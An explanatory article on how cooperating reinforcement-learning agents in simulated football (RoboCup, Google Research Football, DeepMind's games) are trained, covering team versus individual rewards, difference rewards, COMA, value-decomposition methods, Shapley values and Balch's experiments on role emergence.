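# What simulated team sports reveal about credit assignment and role emergence among cooperating agents

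## What are the simulated football games, and how do agents learn to play them?

Simulated football is a computer game in which programs control the players. Researchers have built such games since the 1990s to study cooperation among agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act on them. Football suits this research because each player decides alone, often with a partial view of the pitch, while the whole team shares the score. The longest-running games come from RoboCup, an international robot-football competition. RoboCup's grand challenge is to beat a human football team by 2050, and Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trace it to 1996 in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*.

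Programmers wrote the behaviour of many strong RoboCup teams by hand. Other players learn their behaviour, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

### A two-player attack

A small scene from Google Research Football illustrates the method. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) released the simulator for this kind of research. Two attackers try to score from the edge of the penalty area. One has the ball out wide, next to a defender. The other is unmarked in the centre, facing the goalkeeper. The scene ends when the team scores or loses the ball, when play stops, or after 400 frames.

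At each moment a player receives an *observation*, such as the positions of the ball and the other players, and picks an *action*, such as a pass or a shot. It chooses the action using a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network. It then receives a *reward*, which in the simplest case is plus one for a goal and zero otherwise. If both attackers receive that plus one no matter who scored, it is a team reward. An individual reward depends on what one player did.

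Training consists of playing the scene many thousands of times and nudging each policy towards actions that more reward tended to follow. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, write the quantity that a player tries to raise in roughly this form:

J(πᵢ; π₋ᵢ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here πᵢ is the player's own policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the player's rewards at successive steps. E means the average over many games. The discount γ is a number slightly below one, so a goal scored now counts for more than one scored later.

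Learning is difficult because a player's teammates, whose policies are included in π₋ᵢ, are part of its environment, and that environment changes as they learn. This is called non-stationarity. Suppose the wide player scores on 20% of its own shots. Its passes reach the central player 80% of the time, but the central player is a beginner and converts only one in ten. Passing then yields a goal 8% of the time, so the wide player rightly learns to shoot. If the central player improves until it converts half its chances, passing yields a goal 40% of the time and becomes the better choice, although the pitch, the ball and the defender haven't changed. But as long as the wide player keeps shooting, the central player never gets the practice that would make passing worthwhile.

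### The RoboCup simulators

RoboCup runs two simulation leagues. In Robohub's *Tackling the 3D Simulation League* (2025), league organiser Klaus Dorer explains that the 2D league has a flat pitch and simplified physics, which leaves team strategy as the main problem. Every player is a separate program. According to RoboCup's *Overview* of the simulator, a team may connect eleven players and a coach to a central server, which runs the match in short cycles. A half lasts 3,000 cycles, or about five minutes, and a command that arrives late misses its cycle.

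Players have only patchy information about the game. In *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005), a player receives the distance and angle of visible objects every 150 milliseconds and can turn, dash or kick every 100 milliseconds. The simulator adds random noise to both observations and actions. Players can exchange messages only through the server, which limits their range and length, and Stone and colleagues concluded that teammates therefore have to learn separately and at the same time. RoboCup still runs the league and called for entries to the 2026 competition in Incheon, South Korea, with eleven players and a coach on each side as before.

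In the 3D league, each program must also control a robot's body by moving the individual motors in its arms and legs, so tactics are useless until the robot can stand. The old 3D simulator dated from the early 2000s and, Dorer says, compromised on physics so that the computers of the time could handle 22 robots at once. For 2026 the league moved to a simulator that uses MuJoCo, a physics engine common in machine learning. Under the current rules (RoboCup, 2026), each side has seven players on a pitch of 55 by 36 metres, and each player can send a message of at most ten bytes per cycle. Some things remain easier than on a real robot. In the design that Stefan Glaser, the new simulator's developer, described to Robohub, the server sends players labelled detections ("ball", "arm") with a noisy direction and distance, so they do not have to interpret camera images.

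A full RoboCup match is hard to learn from scratch, so researchers simplified it. In Keepaway, which Stone and colleagues studied, a team of keepers tries to hold on to the ball inside a small square while takers chase it. There are typically three keepers and two takers, and the square is 20 by 20 metres. There are no goals, and players don't have to balance attack and defence. The reward for each decision is the time until the next decision or the end of the episode, so rewards arrive steadily. Only the keeper with the ball learns, and its choice is whether to hold the ball or which teammate to pass to. The other keepers follow a fixed routine for getting open, and the takers also follow fixed rules.

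Half Field Offense adds the goal that Keepaway lacks. In *Half Field Offense in RoboCup Soccer* (Kalyanakrishnan, Liu and Stone, 2007), four attackers play against five defenders, including a goalkeeper, on one half of the pitch. The player with the ball may pass, dribble or shoot. The attackers receive a reward of 1.0 for a goal, −0.1 if the goalkeeper catches the ball or it goes out, −0.2 if another defender wins it, and 0 while they keep it. Goals are rare at first, so untrained agents get little useful feedback, and the learning method used for Keepaway had only limited success.

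The difficulty of such a task depends heavily on what counts as an action. *Half Field Offense* (Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues, 2016) released a public version that offers both body commands, such as a kick with a chosen power and direction, and ready-made skills, such as "shoot" and "dribble". A lone attacker choosing randomly among the ready-made skills scored in 41% of episodes against an empty goal, while one choosing randomly among body commands never approached the ball. This version also leaves out free kicks and offside.

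### Google Research Football and its two rewards

Google Research Football simulates a whole match using ready-made actions. Each player has 19: eight directions of movement, three kinds of pass, a shot, a sliding tackle, dribbling, sprinting, doing nothing, and commands to stop actions already started. A full match is eleven a side and lasts 3,000 steps, with offsides, cards, corners and tiredness. There are also eleven short "academy" scenes, including the two-player attack. Agents don't have to learn to control a body, and the standard observations include every player's position, so they avoid most of the trouble a RoboCup player has in finding out where everyone is. The simulator is still in use. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a custom scene with six opponents.

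By default, the learning program controls only the active player, usually the one on the ball, and a hand-written bot moves the other ten, so a good score in that setting is weak evidence of learned teamwork. Kurach and colleagues also had one policy control one, two or three attackers in a scene with three attackers, one defender and a goalkeeper. After 50 million steps of training, the policy controlling three attackers averaged 0.86 goals per attempt, and the policy controlling one averaged 0.68. After 5 million steps the single-player policy had been ahead, though results varied widely between runs.

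One of the simulator's two reward schemes, *scoring*, gives plus one for a goal and minus one for conceding. This reward measures exactly what the designer wants, but an untrained agent may go a very long time without scoring, because several things must go right in sequence to produce a goal.

The *checkpoint* reward also rewards moving the ball toward the opponent's goal. Kurach and colleagues divide the opponent's part of the pitch into ten zones by distance from the goal. The first time in an episode that the team has the ball in a zone, it earns 0.1. When the team scores, it also receives any checkpoint rewards it has not yet collected. An attack that passes through seven zones and then breaks down therefore earns 0.7, while the scoring reward would give nothing. A first goal is worth 2.0 in total whether the team walked the ball in or shot from distance, so the team has no reason to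 carry the ball through every zone before shooting. In a full match, no checkpoint rewards remain after that first goal.

Rewards like this, given for behaviour that the designer expects to help, are called shaping rewards, and they can make a large difference. Kurach and colleagues trained agents with one common learning algorithm for 500 million steps against the hardest built-in opponent, in the default setting with bots as teammates. The average goal difference was −0.47 with the scoring reward and +3.15 with the checkpoint reward. But a shaping reward depends on the designer's guess about what leads to goals, and an agent may find ways to collect it that the designer did not foresee.

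### DeepMind's physics-based games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built two-a-side football games that have few rules and depend mostly on simulated physics. In the 2019 version, each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm strikes the ball. It chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. Liu and colleagues switched off contact between players, so fouls are impossible, and ended each match at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

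The 2021 version keeps two players a side and replaces the sphere with a humanoid that has 56 joints, all of which the policy must control every 30 milliseconds. Players can now collide, fall over and get up. Liu and colleagues also dropped more of football's rules. The ball bounces off the edge of the pitch, so there are no throw-ins, and there are no fouls, including handball. Players receive exact measurements instead of simulated vision. When a goal is scored, both teammates receive the reward.

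A team of two has only one possible receiver for a pass, so these games test coordination between partners far better than they test the organisation of a full team.

### How the players train

Anyone training a team of agents must first decide how many policies to train. Under *parameter sharing*, all teammates use copies of one network, so every player's experience improves the same policy. Each humanoid team consisted of two copies of one policy. Each copy acted on its own observations, and its inputs did not include a player number to distinguish it from its teammate.

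The team also needs opponents. In *self-play*, agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves, so the opposition improves as they do and nobody has to supply a strong opponent. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) follows the method from backgammon in the 1990s to modern team games. Agents that train against a fixed opponent can learn narrow tricks. Kurach and colleagues trained agent A against the built-in bot, then agent B against a frozen copy of A. B beat A by an average of nearly twelve goals, but conceded slightly more goals than it scored against the bot, which A had beaten comfortably.

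*Population-based training* guards against this by training many agents at once. The 2019 DeepMind game had 32 agents, and each match used four chosen at random, so every agent played with and against a variety of others. If an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could copy the stronger agent's network, with small random changes to settings such as the weight of each shaping reward. Selection depended on match results, so a set of shaping rewards survived only if it helped agents win.

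In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the learning algorithm has access to the full state of the game during training, but the finished policies use only each player's own observations. *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to RoboCup 2D, where the coach program supplies the full state of the match during training while each player acts on its local view. Li and colleagues found this approach dominant in the video games they reviewed. It reduces the problem of teammates changing their behaviour, because the algorithm can take into account what the others were doing. DeepMind's 2019 players learned without it, each independently.

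### Credit, roles and joint exploits

Three separate matters are easy to confuse when such a team plays well or badly. The first is credit assignment, which means working out how much each player, and each of its actions, contributed to the result. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe an episode in which one attacker passes to a second, who dribbles, exchanges passes with a third and shoots. The opening pass earns a reward of 1.0 if the shot goes in but −0.1 if the goalkeeper catches it, although the passer did nothing different. A fourth attacker, who never touched the ball, learns nothing in either case.

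Teammates have roles when they settle into lasting differences in behaviour, such as one staying back while another goes forward. Two copies of the same network can behave differently only because they receive different observations or because their policy picks actions at random. We can't infer from how the goals were credited whether this is enough to produce a goalkeeper and a striker, or whether the team would benefit from having them.

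A joint exploit is behaviour by several players together that earns reward without achieving what the designer wanted. RoboCup's organisers clearly expect exploits. The 2026 rules of the 3D league forbid "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation", and the older 2D guidelines stop a goalkeeper from repeatedly kicking and catching the ball to carry it safely around the penalty area. Those exploits need only one player. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues considered a bonus of 0.01 for every completed pass, which they found unnecessary, and this could have allowed a joint exploit. Two attackers could collect the bonus indefinitely by passing the ball back and forth far from goal. Better credit assignment would not prevent this, because each pass would earn the team its bonus, and a more accurate learning signal would teach both players to do it faster.

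## How can a team's result be divided into credit for each player?

Consider an attack by three players. A passer P delivers the ball, a shooter S finishes the move, and a decoy D makes a run that pulls a defender out of the way without ever touching the ball. Their chance of scoring depends on which of them play their parts:

| Players who play their parts | Chance of a goal |
|---|---|
| P, S and D | 0.6 |
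| P and S | 0.4 |
| S alone, or S and D | 0.1 |
| Any group without S | 0 |

The decoy's run raises the chance of a goal from 0.4 to 0.6 if P passes and S shoots, and otherwise has no effect.

The crudest way to divide the credit is to give it all to whoever touched the ball last. S then gets 0.6 per attack on average and the other two get nothing, so a decoy that learns from this rule stops making decoy runs and goes looking for the ball. P has no reason to pass either. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) argued more generally that individual rewards often fail to encourage players to make sacrifices for the team.

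### The plain team reward

The plain team reward requires no information beyond the score, and it can't give teammates conflicting goals. Over enough attacks, the decoy also learns to make the run, because the average reward is 0.6 with it and 0.4 without it.

The decoy may need many attacks to detect the gap of 0.2 between the two averages, because each attack produces either a goal or nothing. If P and S always play their parts, about 50 attacks with the run and 50 without will make the gap twice as large as its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. But P and S are usually learning too. If each of them plays its part in a random half of the attacks, the run helps only in the quarter of attacks where both do. The two averages then become 0.175 and 0.125, and the decoy needs about 400 attacks of each kind. If the run helped only when a fourth, equally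 unreliable player also did its job, the gap would halve again.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two ways of estimating how training should change a player's policy. One uses the value of all players' actions together, and the other uses only the value of the player's own action, averaged over what its teammates might do. They proved that the first estimate has more variance than the second, and that the excess can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

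The number of agents also limits how quickly a team can learn from a shared reward, regardless of teammates' exploration. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, imagined n agents that each have one right and one wrong action, and whose only feedback is the share of agents that chose correctly. That share has n + 1 possible values, so m trials can distinguish at most (n + 1)ᵐ of the 2ⁿ possible answers. A learner therefore needs at least (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1) trials to do well in the worst case, which is roughly linear in n. If every agent instead sees its own reward and affects only a few neighbours, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of n. With the shared reward, the lower bound is about 2,800 trials for 100,000 traffic lights, one of Bagnell and Ng's examples, but less than one for eleven footballers. The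 number of players therefore doesn't in itself make a football team's reward hard to learn from, and noise is a much bigger problem.

A team reward can also discourage a player from trying. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a two-player football team in which one player has become the better scorer. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to avoid shooting and never gets the practice it needs. Researchers use the term "lazy agent" for a player that does little because a teammate already earns the shared reward.

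### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the team's result with what the team would have achieved without one player:

Dᵢ = G(team) − G(team with i removed or replaced by a default)

G is the team's result, here its chance of scoring. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces difference rewards to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in the early 2000s. In the three-player attack, P receives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, S receives 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and D, the decoy, receives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The decoy earns this 0.2 for running and would earn nothing for standing still. If P loses the ball, the decoy's difference reward is zero whether or not it runs, so P's mistake no longer counts against the run.

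As Foerster and colleagues point out, the second term of this reward doesn't depend on what player i did, so any action that raises Dᵢ must also raise G and help the team at that moment. The choice of default changes how much the decoy earns, but not which of its actions earns most.

The second term is hard to find because it depends on how the attack would have gone without the run. Finding out usually means going back to the same position in a simulator and playing on with the decoy standing still. A team of eleven needs eleven such replays for every decision being assessed. If chance decides whether a shot goes in, subtracting one random outcome from another also adds noise, so the designer has to average many replays or use the same random draws in both versions. Researchers have tried to estimate the missing term with a learned function instead, but they still have to choose a default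 action, and it often isn't obvious what a footballer's default should be.

The three difference rewards add up to 1.3, although the team scores only 0.6 goals per attack. The team loses most of its chance of scoring if either P or S drops out, so the rule gives each of them full credit for that part. This does no harm in training, where each player only compares its own options, but it means the rewards can't be used as shares of the team's total. The rule can also give too little credit when players are redundant. If a second decoy could pull away the same defender, the team would lose nothing when only one of the two stopped running, so both would receive zero. Each may then stop running, and if both stop in the same attack, the team's scoring rate falls back to 0.4.

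### COMA

Foerster and colleagues designed their method, known as COMA, to avoid both the replays and the default action. During training, a network called a critic sees the full state of the game and learns to estimate Q(s, u), the future reward to expect if the players take the joint action u in state s. COMA then credits player a with

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

The sum runs over every action u′ that player a could have taken. The term πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) is the probability that the player's policy would have chosen u′ given τᵃ, what the player has seen and done so far. The teammates' actions, u⁻ᵃ, stay fixed. The player's own average behaviour thus replaces the default.

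Suppose P and S play their parts and the decoy runs half the time. The critic should value the attack at 0.6 with the run and 0.4 without it, for an average of 0.5. Relative to that average, running earns the decoy +0.1 and standing still earns −0.1. Once the decoy runs in 90% of attacks, the average rises to 0.58, so running earns only +0.02 and standing still earns −0.18. If P fails to pass, the attack is worth 0.1 whether or not the decoy runs, so the decoy receives zero credit.

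COMA uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Its critic stays a manageable size because it takes the teammates' actions as input and has one output for each action of the player being evaluated. With the 19 actions of Google Research Football, a network with one output for every joint action would need 6,859 outputs for three players and more than 100 trillion for eleven. On small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better than the other methods of its type that Foerster and colleagues tried.

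However, the credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates, and if the decoy has rarely run, the critic has few examples from which to estimate what a run would have done. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also objected that a critic of this kind becomes impractical to train beyond a handful of agents and that the method can't reuse experience from older policies, which makes it slow to learn. Kuba and colleagues showed that COMA removes the noise that teammates cause but leaves the noise from the player's own exploration. They derived the baseline with the least possible variance, which improved COMA in StarCraft and simulated robot tasks.

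Given how the decoy's teammates currently play, running beats standing still by the same margin, on average, under the team reward, the difference reward and COMA's credit. The methods differ in how many attacks it takes to detect that margin. None of them helps a decoy whose passer never passes, because the run then earns no extra reward, just as passing to a beginner was a poor choice for the wide player in the two-player attack.

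### Value decomposition

Value decomposition trains players from the team's rewards, without giving any player an explicit reward of its own. Each player i has a network that estimates a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each action aᵢ, using only hᵢ, the player's own history of observations and actions. During training, a second component combines the players' values into one team value, Q_tot, and the algorithm adjusts the networks and this component together until Q_tot matches the rewards the team collects. After training, the designer can discard the second component, and each player takes the action with the highest Qᵢ.

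That only works if the players' separate choices add up to the team's best joint action:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

Here "argmax" means the action with the highest value. Researchers call this condition *individual-global-max*. It saves computation because eleven players with 19 actions each need to compare only 209 values in total, instead of trillions of combinations.

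Sunehag and colleagues met the condition in the simplest way, by adding the values up:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

The method, called value-decomposition networks (VDN), did much better in two-player maze games than players who learned separately from the team reward, and better than a single controller for both players. It needs only the team reward and each player's observations.

A sum can't express teamwork properly, though. If all eight combinations of who plays their part in the three-player attack count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at −0.125 and adds 0.2 if P plays its part, 0.3 if S does and 0.05 if D does. This gives the full attack a 0.425 chance of success, when the true chance is 0.6, and gives the attack in which nobody does anything a negative chance. Each player still does best by playing its part, so the team makes the right choice. But the sum averages the attacks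 in which the decoy's run helps with those in which it doesn't. This shrinks the decoy's margin from 0.2 to 0.05, which training noise can easily hide.

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues first published in 2018, replaces the sum with a mixing network. The network can bend and weight the players' values in complicated ways, as long as raising one player's value never lowers the team's:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every player i

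Such a mix is *monotonic*. QMIX enforces this by allowing no negative weights in its mixing network. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the game, so the decoy's value can count for a lot in one position and very little in another. A monotonic mix can represent the three-player attack exactly, because no player in it ever hurts the team by playing their part. It values the run at the full 0.2 when P and S play their parts. In Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft tests, QMIX did better than VDN, COMA and players who learned independently.

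### When one player's best action depends on another's

Suppose two teammates are close to a loose ball and need to make the same choice. If both attack it, they win the ball, and if both stay back, they keep their formation, but a player who attacks alone leaves a gap.

| | Second player attacks | Second player leaves |
|---|---|---|
| First player attacks | 1 | 0 |
| First player leaves | 0 | 1 |

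A monotonic mix cannot represent this table. The first player's network has to rank either attacking or leaving higher, and the mix preserves that ranking whatever the second player does. But attacking is better if the second player also attacks and worse otherwise. Rashid and colleagues acknowledged this limit, which applies whenever a player's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

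Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, found a way round part of the problem. They split each player's value into Vᵢ, the value of its best action, and Aᵢ, the amount by which another action falls short. Aᵢ is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the rest. Then

Q_tot = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ, with every λᵢ > 0

QPLEX lets the weights λᵢ depend on the whole joint action, which QMIX does not allow. Suppose the team value is 1 if both players attack, 0.8 if both leave, and 0 if only one leaves. QPLEX can make the two Vᵢ sum to 1 and give each player a shortfall of −1 for leaving. If one player leaves alone, a weight of 1 reduces the team value to 0. If both leave, weights of 0.1 subtract only 0.2, which gives 0.8. Wang and colleagues proved that QPLEX can represent every team value that meets the individual-global-max condition.

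The condition still cannot hold for the original table, in which both options are worth exactly 1. Fu, Yu and colleagues proved this in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for a game that differs only in the names of one player's actions. If both pairs of actions are best, each player has to value attacking and leaving equally. Those values don't show which pair to aim for, and the condition would count one player attacking alone as equally good. When Fu and colleagues fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the game, all three had errors that remained. Players who learned separate policies directly, without a decomposed value, could settle on one of the two solutions.

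*MAVEN* (2019) points out that a team can sometimes choose well with a value function that is wrong. In the 1-and-0.8 version of the loose ball, the closest monotonic fit still ranks attacking together first. The serious failures come when a lone attempt brings a large penalty. In *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), Hu, Cui and colleagues tested a game with one bold action and two safe ones. The players earn 12 if both are bold, lose 12 if only one is, and earn 0 if neither is. QMIX learned a value of −12 for the bold pair and played safe. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes the same error in a game whose best pair is worth 8, and the error doesn't come from too little computing or from failing to try every action. *MAVEN* proves that, within a fixed training time, a higher rate of random actions can even lower QMIX's chance of learning the best action.

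QPLEX handled a similar game with penalties of −12, and it was the best method on up to eight of 17 StarCraft tasks and behind on two. Its flexibility requires a larger network. In the small game, a bigger network for the weights learned faster, but Wang and colleagues used a small one for StarCraft because complex networks are harder to train there. In football, better decomposition alone has not been enough. In *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept QPLEX's decomposition and added a bonus for players who behaved differently from one another. Their method beat plain QPLEX on three Google Research Football scenes.

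Hu and colleagues asked whether the constraint was necessary. They removed it from QMIX, so the mixing network could combine the players' values in any way. Without the constraint, the actions that each player rates highest may not form the best joint action. But when the players mostly took their highest-rated actions, with occasional random ones, the unconstrained version learned the correct 12 for the bold pair and chose it. With a bonus for exploring new situations and a different update rule, it also won more often than QMIX and QPLEX on three Google Research Football attacks, improving slowly at first and then sharply.

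Hu and colleagues explain this with a proof that any solution in which the players' preferred actions are wrong is unstable, so training moves away from it. The proof can't be right as it stands, because the error they analyse is a weighted sum of squares. Such a sum is never negative, so a solution with zero error is a minimum and can't be the unstable saddle point they describe. They also assume a single best joint action, which rules out the loose ball with two equally good solutions. The case for dropping the constraint therefore depends on the experiments, but the football comparison changed the exploration and the update rule as well as the mixing network.

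A different weakness appears when the best joint action changes during training, as it does when a teammate learns to score. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) trained two players on a game with three good pairs of actions, worth 8, 7 and 6, then swapped the values of the best and worst of these pairs. Weighted QMIX, a version of QMIX that gives more weight to actions it has undervalued, did not follow the change. Plain QMIX failed both before and after the swap.

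One remedy is to learn the three best joint actions, with a separate value function for each. During training, the players keep trying all three, favoring those that currently look most valuable, and they communicate so that everyone tries the same one. They don't need to communicate during play. Across six hard StarCraft tasks, the method won 73% of games and QMIX won 44%. When the players chose separately which of the three to try, the method won 46%, so most of the gain depended on exploring together. The method also outperformed the others tested on Google Research Football attacks with three and four attackers, but it needs more memory and computation.

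All of these value-decomposition methods need some reward to divide, and Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that they explore poorly when rewards are rare. Their method adds a memory of situations that led to success and a bonus for returning to similar ones. Some situations only resemble past successes, so the method shrinks the bonus when the remembered values are inconsistent from one step to the next. It raised win rates on football tasks by an average of 28 percentage points over the best earlier method with such a memory.

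### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing what a group earns together. Imagine that the players join the team one at a time. Each receives whatever its arrival adds to the result, and the Shapley value is the average over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ G(C with i) − G(C) ]

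The sum is over every group C that doesn't include player i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which the players before i are exactly those in C.

Three players can arrive in six orders. The decoy adds 0.2 if P and S are both already there, and nothing otherwise. That happens in two of the six orders, so the decoy receives 0.2 × 2/6, or about 0.067. The same calculation gives P about 0.217 and S about 0.317, and the three credits sum to the team's total of 0.6. This is the only rule that always divides the exact total, gives interchangeable players equal credit, gives nothing to a player who never changes the result, and adds up consistently over separate games. It also works better for the redundant decoys, since each would receive about 0.017 instead of the zero they get from the difference reward.

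Calculating these values requires knowing how well every possible group of players would do. Three players form eight groups, counting the empty one, and eleven form 2,048. Sampling random orders in which players join the team reduces the work, but the designer still has to decide how a football team missing seven players would behave. Most of these groups will never play, so there are no results to show how well they would do. Valuing real players involves the same problem, because nobody can replay a match without one of them.

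A decoy that learned from its Shapley value would still prefer running to standing still, but by only 0.067, compared with 0.2 under the difference reward. It could also learn the wrong action. Suppose the decoy can instead drop back to offer S another pass. Dropping back raises the chance of a goal without P from 0.1 to 0.4, but it leaves the defender in place, so the chance with all three players is 0.5, compared with 0.6 when the decoy runs. The decoy's Shapley value for dropping back is about 0.083, more than for the run, because it includes the decoy's contribution to attacks without P, even if P is always there. The difference reward is higher for the run, at 0.2 compared with 0.1 for dropping back.

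## Does it matter whether the player or the team is rewarded?

The reward can change what kind of team emerges and how quickly it learns. In *Learning Roles*, Balch (1997) trained teams of four simulated football robots under two rewards and kept everything else the same.

### Balch's robots

The game was simple. Walls surrounded the pitch, the goals were as wide as the pitch, and a robot moved the ball by bumping into it. Each robot based its decisions only on whether it was behind the ball, and had three ready-made skills: run at the ball, get behind it, or drop into the back third of the pitch. A policy named one skill for each of the two situations, so there were only nine possible policies. The opponents were a fixed, hand-written team of three forwards and a goalkeeper with the same skills.

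Each robot learned separately using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. Under the team reward, all four robots received plus one when the team scored and minus one when it conceded. Under the individual reward, only the robot nearest the ball at that moment received this reward.

Balch trained ten teams under each reward, for 100 games each. Teams trained with the team reward beat the hand-written side by an average of 6 points to 4, even counting their first games. Those trained with individual rewards lost by an average of 4 to 6, and all ten ended up with four identical forwards. Every team trained with the team reward had one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two players that Balch called mid-backs. All three types got behind the ball whenever they were in front of it, and differed only in what they did next. The forward ran at the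 ball, the goalkeeper dropped back, and the mid-back stayed between the ball and its own goal.

Balch measured the variety in a team with *social entropy*:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the team that follows policy k. A team of four identical robots has an entropy of 0, and a team of four different ones has an entropy of 2. A team with one forward, one goalkeeper and two mid-backs has an entropy of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the value Balch reported for teams trained with the team reward.

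Balch argues that the team ended up with four forwards because the individual reward gave no robot a reason to defend. A goalkeeper is often the robot closest to the ball when the other side scores and hardly ever when its own side does, so it receives penalties and few rewards. But this is a fault of the particular rule, which is close to giving all the credit to whoever touched the ball last. A difference reward is also specific to one player, yet it would reward a goalkeeper for a save because the team would have conceded without the goalkeeper. Balch's experiment is therefore good evidence against this rule but much weaker evidence against individual rewards in general.

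The individual reward had one advantage, which was that robots changed their policies less often. After 100 games, they did so 0.05 times per game, compared with 0.25 under the team reward. In teams that had not settled under the team reward, one robot was switching between goalkeeper and mid-back, perhaps because its choice barely affected the score.

### The opposite result in foraging

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Balch made the same comparison with up to eight simulated robots that collected red and blue objects and delivered them to matching bins. The team reward again produced the most varied teams, but this time those teams performed worst. Robots rewarded only for their own deliveries did as well as the best hand-written team. So did robots given a shaping reward for steps such as picking up an object, which learned fastest and varied least.

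Balch was not sure why the results differed, but suggested that football needs a team while a single robot can forage alone. A related explanation may be that rewarding each foraging robot for its own deliveries comes close to a difference reward, without the noise that teammates add, whereas rewarding the footballer nearest the ball does not. A foraging team's result is roughly the sum of what its members deliver, so if one robot is removed, the team loses about as many objects as that robot would have brought.

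The variety in the foraging teams may not have been specialisation. Those robots started with different random policies, and under the team reward a robot wandering aimlessly earned a reward whenever a teammate made a delivery. Some of the variety may therefore have been ineffective behaviour that training never removed. The football robots all started with the same blank estimates, so their differences must have developed during training.

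### A shared policy with a team reward

*Learning Team Strategies* (Sałustowicz, Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1998) gave all the players on a team the same policy and the same reward. It compared two ways of learning this policy. One was value learning, which estimated the future reward from each action using linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs. The other searched directly through small computer programs. It drew ten programs at random, played a full game with each, and made programs like the best one more likely to be drawn in the next round.

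Both methods trained against an opponent that chose actions at random from a set that favoured shooting at the correct goal. The table gives each method's best average goal difference over 20 test games, alongside the result for a hand-written team whose players all chased the ball and shot.

| Players per team | Hand-written | Program search | Value learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 310 | 42 |
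| 3 | 481 | 359 | 70 |
| 11 | 364 | 481 | 154 |

Chasing the ball worked best in small teams, but with eleven players the program search found something better.

Sałustowicz and colleagues gave several reasons for the trouble with value learning. The linear networks were too simple, and players could not see everything that mattered. Credit was also a problem, because after a goal the network raised its estimates for all the players' recent actions, including those that had nothing to do with the goal. Learning was unstable because the estimated values of different actions were so close that a small correction could change which one the players preferred, and with eleven players every game brought eleven sets of corrections to the same networks. When the researchers further trained a network that was winning by 418 goals over 20 games, its performance collapsed within a few games. In one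 run, all the players began to favour moving forward, did badly, and then stopped moving forward even when they should have.

Confusion over which teammate deserved credit can't be the main reason value learning did worse than the program search, because it was already far behind with one player, who had no teammates. It also stayed behind when players had a richer set of actions and the positions of all the other players as inputs. With eleven players, the program search then reached a goal difference of 530, and value learning reached 46. Value-learning methods with deeper networks, such as QMIX, have since learned to play football scenes, so the 1998 failure is stronger evidence against linear networks than against learning values from a team reward.

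The program search rates each program by the final score of a game. Because every player runs the same program, the search doesn't have to assign credit to individual players or actions. The drawback is that a game with thousands of decisions provides only one number to learn from. If each player had its own program, the score would no longer show which of the eleven programs were good.

### Learning to pass and to get open

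In keepaway, the best reward can differ between two parts of the same task. In *Learning Complementary Multiagent Behaviors* (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, 2010), three keepers learned both when to pass and how to get open, which had previously been a fixed routine.

For passing, each keeper had its own policy and earned the usual Keepaway reward, the time until its next decision or the end of the episode. This reward goes to one player but measures the team's success. Suppose a keeper passes 3 seconds into an episode, gets the ball back and passes again at 7 seconds, and the takers win the ball at 12 seconds. The keeper earns 4 for the first pass and 5 for the second, a total of 9, which is how many seconds the team kept the ball after the first pass.

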